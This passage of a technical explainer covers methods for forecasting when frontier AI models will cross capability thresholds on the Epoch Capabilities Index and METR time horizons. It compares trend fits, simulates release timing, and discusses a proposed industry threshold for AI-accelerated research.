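| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 194 (September data: 200) | 144.9 | 144.6 |
| o3 | 216 | 147.1 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | 271 | 148.0 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | 329 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 390 | 150.5 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 432 | 153.4 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 455 | 154.7 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 511 | 155.9 | 156.2 |
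| GPT-5.4 Pro | 539 | 157.9 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 588 | 161.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 635 | 161.0 (not a record) | 162.5 |

With the July scores, the release-point line uses 12 records, and the step model runs from day 0 to day 635 (9 June 2026). With the September scores, the line uses 13 records, and the step model can also extend to 1 September.

| Fit | Points a year | Reaches 160 | Reaches 170 | Reaches 180 |
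|---|---|---|---|---|
| July scores, release-point line | 13.6 | 1 May 2026 | 24 January 2027 | 19 October 2027 |
| July scores, step line to 9 June | 14.3 | 15 May 2026 | 25 January 2027 | 7 October 2027 |
| September scores, release-point line | 14.2 | 20 April 2026 | 2 January 2027 | 17 September 2027 |
| September scores, step line to 9 June | 14.7 | 8 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 | 18 September 2027 |
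| September scores, step line to 1 September | 14.5 | 12 May 2026 | 19 January 2027 | 29 September 2027 |
| September scores, interpolated to 9 June | 13.9 | 23 April 2026 | 11 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |

With evenly spaced releases, a step line always gives later dates than a release-point line, and the difference grows for higher scores. With the July scores, the difference shrinks and then reverses. The step line gives a date 14 days later for a score of 160, one day later for 170, and 12 days earlier for 180. The two lines cross in mid-February 2027, at a score of about 171. The step line starts lower because of the frontier's lag, but it climbs 5% faster, so it gains about 18 days a year on the release-point line.

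So the rule that step fits give later dates fails here, but small revisions to the scores, one extra record and 84 summer days without a new record were enough to change which fit gives the earlier date for 180. With the September scores and the same window, the step line gives a date 18 days later for 160, 10 days later for 170 and one day later for 180. If the window also includes the 84 days, the differences grow to 23, 17 and 12 days, and the lines don't cross until 2029.

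The release dates alone explain most of the steeper slope. If every record had scored exactly what Epoch AI's line gives for its release date, a step fit ending on 9 June would still rise by 14.8 points a year, 4% faster than the line. Extending the window to 1 September reduces the difference to 2%, because the long final gap increases the frontier's lag again. The interpolated fit has no lag and a slope of only 13.9 points a year, which also suggests that release frequency is the cause.

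The step line's earlier date for 180 is still not a useful forecast. After the July lines cross, the step line predicts a frontier higher than a typical new record. An unusually strong model can cause such a gap while it holds the lead, but more frequent releases can't.

Newer scores leave the release-point line almost unchanged. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Both models came out in the first days of that month, when the extended line was at 165.3. Adding them to the 13 records gives a slope of 14.1 points a year. This is only a rough check, because the new scores are rounded and come from a later edition of the index, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 instead of 161.06. A step fit that ends in early September gives the two new models almost no weight.

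### Whether progress itself sped up

More frequent releases can make steady progress look like acceleration, so a test for acceleration should give the same answer when the data don't carry scores forward. Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026 on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from answers to individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks
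- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

It compared eight curves on each. One was a single straight line, another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend at one date. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time. The mildest accelerates very slightly, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

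A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI ranked the curves by their prediction errors over the next six months. It refitted them as it added each new observation. The first fits used data up to June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2, so that every curve had at least four or five points.

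The ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on these three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test did not determine how fast future progress will be. Long forecasts therefore remain very uncertain, since a straight line and a hyperbola can give similar predictions over six months and then very different dates.

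A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for. The result is also weak evidence against acceleration, because the data cover only about a year before the first reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models on the results. We can infer less from them about tasks that are harder to check.

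These conclusions held in all four versions of the data, including the interpolated one, so carrying scores forward did not produce them. The change is also too large for release frequency to explain. On the ECI, the frontier's mean age fell from 123 days before o1-mini to 32 days after it, and the midpoints of the two periods are 591 days apart. If the models had improved at a constant pace, the fall in age would have made the frontier appear to rise about 15% faster, but the slopes of Epoch AI's two lines differ by more than a factor of two.

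One weakness of the separate lines is that they rely on hindsight. In mid-2024, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because no company had released one. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies began to let models use more computing power when answering, trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning, and had them write out long chains of reasoning. The test shows that progress sped up around then, but it can't separate the effects of these changes.

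### Finding the date of a change

Another approach is to let the data choose when the trend changed. One analyst on an online forum did this with METR's record-setting models, fitting two straight lines that meet at a *breakpoint*. The analyst compared this fit with a single line using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Like the AIC, it penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better:

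BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of values the fit estimates. The bent line had the lower BIC.

The analyst put the break in February or March 2024 and concluded that reasoning models were an imperfect explanation, because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September. A commenter who had worked with such fits warned that breakpoints are often unstable. The analyst then repeatedly removed a random fifth of the models and refitted the lines. The middle half of the resulting breakpoints ran from late February to early May 2024. One in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, and only one in twenty fell after about mid-May 2024. The exact date is therefore uncertain, but the breakpoint consistently falls before the release of the first reasoning model.

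The early date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. Two connected trend lines can't represent a sudden jump. If the level jumps and the slope steepens on the same day, the best-fitting bent line starts to climb earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's two ECI lines show how large this effect can be. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and rises about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet 220 days earlier, in early February 2024. METR's data use a different measure, but a similar jump there would produce a breakpoint much like the one the analyst found.

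The analyst later drew separate lines for models with and without long chains of reasoning, this time including models that had not set records, and thought the result supported reasoning as the cause. That agrees with the April test, but training methods changed at about the same time, which is a problem for both comparisons.

Breakpoint tests on step data can mistake a change in release frequency for a change in the rate of progress. Suppose every toy model lies on the one-point-a-month line, but the first gap lasts 12 months and all later gaps last three. The frontier is flat for a year and then rises by almost a point a month. A test would find a clear break at month 12, although only the release frequency changed. GPT-4's long lead could similarly produce a break in early 2024 in a step series that starts in March 2023.

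### A safety threshold based on the gain between releases

Release frequency matters for policy when a rule depends on how quickly scores rise. AI companies have said they will take extra precautions if AI begins to speed up AI research itself, but they define that point differently. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the usual rate of progress, measured over a year. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is a substantial acceleration of progress, with no figure given. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum that a company would cross if a model caused progress at least five times as fast as the baseline trend for at least three months.

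To measure this, they take two models from the same company, each of which beat everything the company had released before. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate of improvement is

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times a baseline rate r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. Anterola and colleagues would use the ECI for the scores and take r₀ from a fixed past period, such as 2024. If the baseline period kept moving forward, steady acceleration would raise r₀ too, and progress could become far faster without the company ever crossing the threshold.

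The three months come from making the Anthropic and OpenAI definitions match. Progress at five times the baseline produces an extra 4r₀ a year, so three months of it produces an extra r₀, the same as a full year at double the baseline. A company that moved at five times its usual pace for three months and then returned to normal would end the year with twice its usual progress. The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three.

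A minimum gap also prevents false alarms from releases that are close together. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 scores 4.75 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released 12 days earlier, on 28 May 2026. That is a rate of about 145 points a year. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period of nearly a year, Anthropic's models improved by about 15.5 points a year. Without a minimum gap, this rate would have counted as more than nine times the baseline, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have made all of that gain in 12 days.

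Measurement error has the same effect. If one of the two scores is a point too high or too low, the rate is wrong by about 30 points a year when the releases are 12 days apart, but by only 4 when they are three months apart.

If a company always releases models less than three months apart, the minimum gap prevents any pair of successive releases from crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow a new model to be compared with any earlier model released at least three months before it. As long as progress isn't slowing down, the most recent model that qualifies gives the highest rate, so an auditor only has to check that one. For Claude Fable 5, that model is Claude Opus 4.6, released 124 days earlier. The gain of 7.5 points is a rate of 22 points a year, or 1.4 times the baseline.

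The paper applies the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic calculated these scores from its own selection of benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the public ECI. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152, came out only 61 days earlier, so the paper compares Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. The gain works out to 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. Using Claude Opus 4.6 would give a ratio of 3.3, also below five.

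Five times the baseline is a demanding standard. With a baseline of 15.5 points a year, a company would need to gain about 19 points in three months, almost the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which took the industry nearly 14 months. Anterola and colleagues intend the standard as a minimum that every company should be able to accept, and they point out that it measures past progress. The gain that crosses the threshold happened before the new model existed, so the model's own contribution to research comes on top of it. The scores also can't be used to tell whether AI caused the faster progress or the company bought more computing power.

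The rule handles frequent releases better than infrequent ones. Suppose a company works at five times its usual pace for three months and at its normal pace for the next six, but releases nothing until the end. It averages 2.3 times the baseline over the nine months, so the rule does not detect the burst. A company could also delay a release to lower its measured rate. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the dates when models become available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits if companies hold models back to stay under the threshold.

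## Estimating a threshold date and its uncertainty

The date when a model first reaches a threshold depends on how fast capability rises and on when companies release models. A fitted line gives a single date and leaves out the second part. A forecaster can model the two separately by simulating future releases many times and looking at how the first-crossing dates spread out:

1. Fit a straight line to the scores of record releases at their release dates.
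2. Redraw those releases at random, with replacement, and refit the line to get one plausible slope and level.
3. Draw the time until the next release, given how long the current leader has already led, and then draw the later gaps.
4. Give each simulated model the line's score on its release date, plus a random residual.
5. Carry the best score forward.
6. Record the date of the first model to reach the threshold.
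7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 several thousand times, and report the median date and the range that holds the middle 80% of dates.

Write D for a gap, e for a residual and X for the threshold. Each run then follows

t_i = t_(i−1) + D_i

y_i = a + b t_i + e_i

M_i = max(M_(i−1), y_i)

and the first-crossing date is the first t_i at which M_i ≥ X.

The run below uses a threshold of 170 and starts on 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro had just set an ECI record of 161.3 (on the July 2026 scores). For simplicity, it skips step 2 and uses the fitted line unchanged.

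| Gap drawn | Release date | Line | Residual drawn | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 days | 20 June 2026 | 161.9 | −0.9 | 161.0 | 161.3 |
| 49 days | 8 August 2026 | 163.7 | +1.4 | 165.1 | 165.1 |
| 96 days | 12 November 2026 | 167.3 | +0.3 | 167.6 | 167.6 |
| 42 days | 24 December 2026 | 168.8 | +1.3 | 170.1 | 170.1 |

The first model in this run does not set a record, and the fourth crosses 170 a month before the line does. Other runs cross much later, for instance when a model scores 169.5 and the next release is a long time after it.

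Each step removes one false certainty but keeps an assumption of its own.

| Step | What it corrects | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the releases | Treating the fitted slope as exact | Progress continues along a straight line |
| Drawing the gaps | Treating a model as available on the day the line reaches its score | Future gaps resemble past ones, and companies don't time releases around scores |
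| Allowing for the leader's age | Restarting the clock on the day of the forecast | A long lead is not a sign of slower progress |
| Adding residuals | Treating every model as exactly on trend | Residuals are independent and stay the same size |

Allowing for how long the current leader has led can leave very few past gaps to draw from. According to the July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had led for 76 days as of 8 July 2026. Only two of the 11 earlier gaps were longer, at 96 and 98 days, so every run would put the next release either 20 or 22 days later. Fitting a smooth distribution to the gaps avoids this.

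The simulation also draws the gaps between models from the gaps between actual records, but not every simulated model sets a record. With the ECI's typical gaps and residuals, about one simulated model in eight scores below the one before it, so simulated records come slightly further apart than real ones did. A forecaster could simulate every leading release instead, but would then need a separate trend line for ordinary models.

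### Testing the method on an ECI score of 170

The release-point line, fitted to the 12 records up to GPT-5.5 Pro, reaches 170 on 24 January 2027, and the step line reaches it a day later. The mean wait for a release is 32 days, which moves the release-point estimate to 25 February. Including residuals makes the average crossing date slightly earlier, about 22 February, because an unusually strong model can cross 170 early.

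The spread can be approximated without the simulation. The standard regression formula, used in place of step 2, gives a standard error of 27 days for the date on which the line reaches 170. The gaps and residuals add a standard deviation of 35 days. Combined, these give a standard deviation of 44 days and an 80% range from about 28 December 2026 to 19 April 2027.

Claude Fable 5.2 crossed 170 well before that range began. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As of 11 November, Epoch AI scored it at 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. The crossing came 76 days before the release-point line's date and 105 days before the simulation's central date. The simulated probability of a crossing that early was only about 1%.

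Adding the wait for a release was a reasonable correction, but it made this forecast worse. It moved the date later, and a larger error, a trend line that was too low, had already made the date too late. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6.8 points above the line on its release date, while the 12 records in the fit scatter around the line by about 1.1 points.

The result is similar but milder for an earlier threshold, 160. A line through the nine records up to GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, reaches 160 on 18 May 2026. The simulation's central date would have been in mid-June. GPT-5.5 Pro crossed the threshold on 23 April, just inside the 80% range. Both crossings came early, as a forecaster would expect if progress had sped up, but two are too few to show that the method is biased. Epoch AI also places Claude Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautions that it is one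 data point.

A faster pace could explain much of the error. If the pace had risen from 13.6 to 20 points a year on 23 April 2026, the line would have reached 170 on 28 October, 88 days sooner. Resampling the 12 past releases allows almost no chance of such a change, because scores rose fairly steadily across those releases.

Revisions to the index are another possible cause. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below its November score. Between the two scores, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which provides better-justified uncertainty estimates according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it may not account for the whole drop.

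At 13.6 points a year, three points equal 80 days of progress. Taking three points off Claude Fable 5.2's score would still leave it at 171, so a revision of that size wouldn't change the crossing date of 9 November. But if GPT-6 Astra had scored one point more, the first crossing would have been in early September, about two months earlier. The official crossing date can therefore depend on a difference smaller than the measurement error. In the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.0 has an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about six months of progress at the line's slope.

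The Bayesian method offers a way to deal with this. Epoch AI now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% for Claude Fable 5.1. The same kind of calculation could give the probability that a model has passed 170, which a forecaster could use in step 6 instead of a yes or no.

Traders forecast this crossing better than the trend line did. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a combined 73% probability to scores of 170 or more. The simulation would have given about a 12% chance of a crossing by the end of the year. The market uses the scores Epoch AI reports at year-end, so its forecast allowed for upward revisions. Traders also knew about Claude Mythos Preview, which is missing from Epoch AI's table.

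Now that models have passed 170, a natural next threshold is 180. Adding GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 to the 13 records in the September data raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.9 points a year and moves the date when the line reaches 180 from 17 September 2027 to 18 June 2027. The same approximate calculation puts the first model to reach 180 in mid-July 2027, with an 80% range from early May to mid-September. This estimate is rough because the scores come from two editions of the index and the fit leaves out Claude Fable 5.1's brief lead. The range is also probably too narrow, since it again assumes that the pace won't change.

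### Where to start the trend

The choice of first model in the fit can shift the estimated date more than the wait for a release does. Starting the July fit with GPT-5 instead of o1-mini steepens the line to 16 points a year, and the line reaches 170 on 1 December 2026, 54 days sooner. That date is closer to the actual crossing, but the fit uses only seven models. Starting with o3 gives 29 January 2027, almost the same date as the full fit, so a later start doesn't always give an earlier date.

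The choice of start date has a larger effect on time horizons, because METR's data go back to 2019. In January 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, would take 3.8 more doublings.

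| First year in the trend | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |

The earliest and latest dates are 13 months apart. These doubling times predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The corrected doubling times would be somewhat longer.

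Starting the fit later makes it less likely to mix two different rates of progress. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A single line starting in 2019 or 2023 averages the slower and faster rates. However, Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend from 2024 to early 2025 because it included only seven frontier models.

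The reported frontier horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours, is a rough check on the three doubling times. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they give horizons of about 61, 36 and 25 hours by early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. The middle prediction is closest, but the reported figure is too rough to rule out the other two.

A forecaster who can't choose between start dates can include the choice in the simulation. Before step 1, each run draws a start date at random, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each pace is to continue. This widens the range, which should reflect uncertainty about the start date.

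### METR's forecast for one-month tasks

The 167-hour threshold, one month of full-time work, comes from the first paper on METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees often start being useful to a company after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge for a job in the same way.

The paper estimates the date by making 10,000 random changes to the data for each of several sources of error and extending the refitted trend each time. The changes include redrawing the tasks, test runs and models, trying ten combinations of statistical settings, and multiplying each task's length by a random factor to imitate the spread between human testers. One part of the paper gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, while another gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. If the 2024–2025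 trend continued, the date would be much earlier, with about a 50% chance that it falls in 2027 or before.

These forecasts date from 2025, and the main range now looks late. A horizon of 40 hours in early September 2026 would reach 167 hours in about April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. The ranges did not include future changes in the trend. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about how well the tasks represent real work.

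Their appendix explains why the threshold date depends so much on the slope. At a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would take about 4.8 years to grow from o1's 39 minutes to one month. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by one doubling, or 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

The same reasoning converts errors in a horizon into days. If the true horizon is a fraction f of the measured one, the delay is

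delay = doubling time × log₂(1/f)

The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.6, using a doubling time of 131 days. The reductions come from METR's March 2026 review of its modelling assumptions.

| Change | Effect on the date for 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Adding the ECI's mean wait for a release | 32 days later |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours (10–15% lower horizon) | 20 to 31 days later |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths (about 30% lower) | 67 days later |
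| Largest reduction from alternative success curves (35% lower) | 81 days later |
| Leaving out public tasks (40% lower) | 97 days later |
| A twofold error in the horizon | 131 days earlier or later |
| Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 | 160 days earlier |
| Starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2023 | 247 days later |

The rows overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them together. The 67-day correction is especially uncertain because METR estimated it by adding extra noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

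METR tested each alternative to its logistic success curve by leaving out a family of similar tasks, refitting the curve and predicting the results on those tasks. A version with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best. METR's standard version estimates a separate steepness for each model, which adds noise. This result supports changing the method, but most reasonable choices gave estimates within the existing confidence intervals.

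Those intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.6's runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, starting from 5 hours would put the one-month date in November 2027, and starting from 66 hours would put it in July 2026. A forecaster can reduce this error by starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model, since the line uses every model's score. If the latest model happens to be above trend, this also avoids assuming that later models will be too.

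### Straight lines, accelerating curves and plateaus

The simulation assumes that the fitted line stays straight. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested that assumption on time horizons with a Bayesian model that jointly estimates the tasks' difficulty, the AI models' ability and the trend in ability, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

Four trends fitted the data about equally well: a straight line, a quadratic that steepens, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that levels off. The table gives average dates and 95% intervals for 50% success. The curve that levels off almost never reached the thresholds in the table.

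| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The straight and quadratic trends differ by ten months at the first threshold and by more than two and a half years at the second. In the straight trend, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. At that pace, a horizon of 167 working hours would arrive about a year sooner than the table's first date, so the analysis probably counts all the hours in a calendar month. Its dates therefore aren't directly comparable with METR's.

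The intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exact. The main analysis also used only METR's newer data. A METR researcher guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period since 2019. When refitted to all the data, the four trends fit almost equally well, although a single smooth curve fit the change of pace in 2024 poorly.

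Estimates also disagree when the threshold requires 80% success. On the straight trend, the one-month date is February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty and October 2030 for a task picked at random, because unusually hard tasks pull the average success rate down. According to the analysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. However, a statistician who works with METR had earlier used a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason for the difference is that the analysis with the shorter horizons included tasks whose lengths METR had estimated without timing a human.

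Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the case for a plateau. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models:

h(t) = γ σ(δ₁ t + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the other two parameters set the curve's steepness and timing. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, and slows after that. In the fit, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth was already slowing.

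Later measurements are strong evidence against this curve. On METR's original tasks, o3 and Grok 4, released on either side of the inflection point on 6 June 2025, both had horizons of about 110 minutes. If the curve is at that level at its inflection point, its ceiling is a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out four days before the date on the preprint, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, or about 7 without the public tasks. METR's newer task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion still leaves it below six hours. Only the low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is below that ceiling.

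The sigmoid's lower mean squared error, 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, is also weaker evidence for it than it appears. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, where errors on the newest models dominate. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and that they measured the errors on the same models used to fit the curve.

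Ge and colleagues' second model treats capability as the product of a base model's ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own sigmoid. It puts the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, new technologies can keep overall growth close to exponential as older ones level off, and growth stops when the supply of new technologies runs out. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't contradict that idea in the same way. Ge and colleagues did not intend either model as a forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

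The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so Kwa and colleagues thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau from a trend that shows no sign of levelling off. A simulation can still allow for a plateau by picking a curve shape at random at the start of each run. The forecaster has to choose the probability of each shape by judgement, and should report the share of runs that never cross the threshold instead of dropping those runs.

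### From a trend to a milestone

A benchmark threshold usually stands in for something else, such as the ability to do a software engineer's job. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is a poor stand-in. Naam cites company data from OpenAI and Google, and says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predicted. In this view, a forecast can get the benchmark date right and still predict practical use far too early.

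The choice of which people to compare AI models with can by itself move the estimated date by more than a year. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor 167 hours would take a maintainer about 9 to 33 hours. Reaching tasks that take a maintainer 167 hours would require another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months at 131 days per doubling.

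The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a similar problem with its AI coding milestone, the Automated Coder. The group used to extend METR's trend to the horizon it thought such a system would need. But it wasn't clear what that horizon was, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

In 2026 the group moved most of the weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group extends the uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every d months, going from today's uplift u to the uplift U at the milestone takes

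d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

One author's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These put the milestone 4.25 doublings away, or about 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32 would extend that to 25 months, while keeping it at 20 and shortening the doubling time to 3.6 months would reduce it to 15.

In the group's full model, the pace depends on computing power and on how much AI speeds up its own development. The model combines the uplift estimate with two others, based on time horizons and company revenue, in a weighted mixture.

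None of these methods samples release dates. The milestone depends on what a company has internally, so the delay before public release doesn't matter, but the company may still have to wait for its next AI model to finish training. A recent version of the full forecasting model simulates that training, so a new research idea no longer improves the leading AI model immediately. This change mainly slows the predicted progress after the milestone.

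The group does correct for a leading model that is above trend. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, with uplift minus 1 doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which was available by the end of that period, was well above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. The group therefore assigned the model the later date at which the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Forecasters can make the same correction whenever they start from an unusually strong model.

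Its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no slowdown imposed by governments. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. One author thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% to allow for errors that the model doesn't include.
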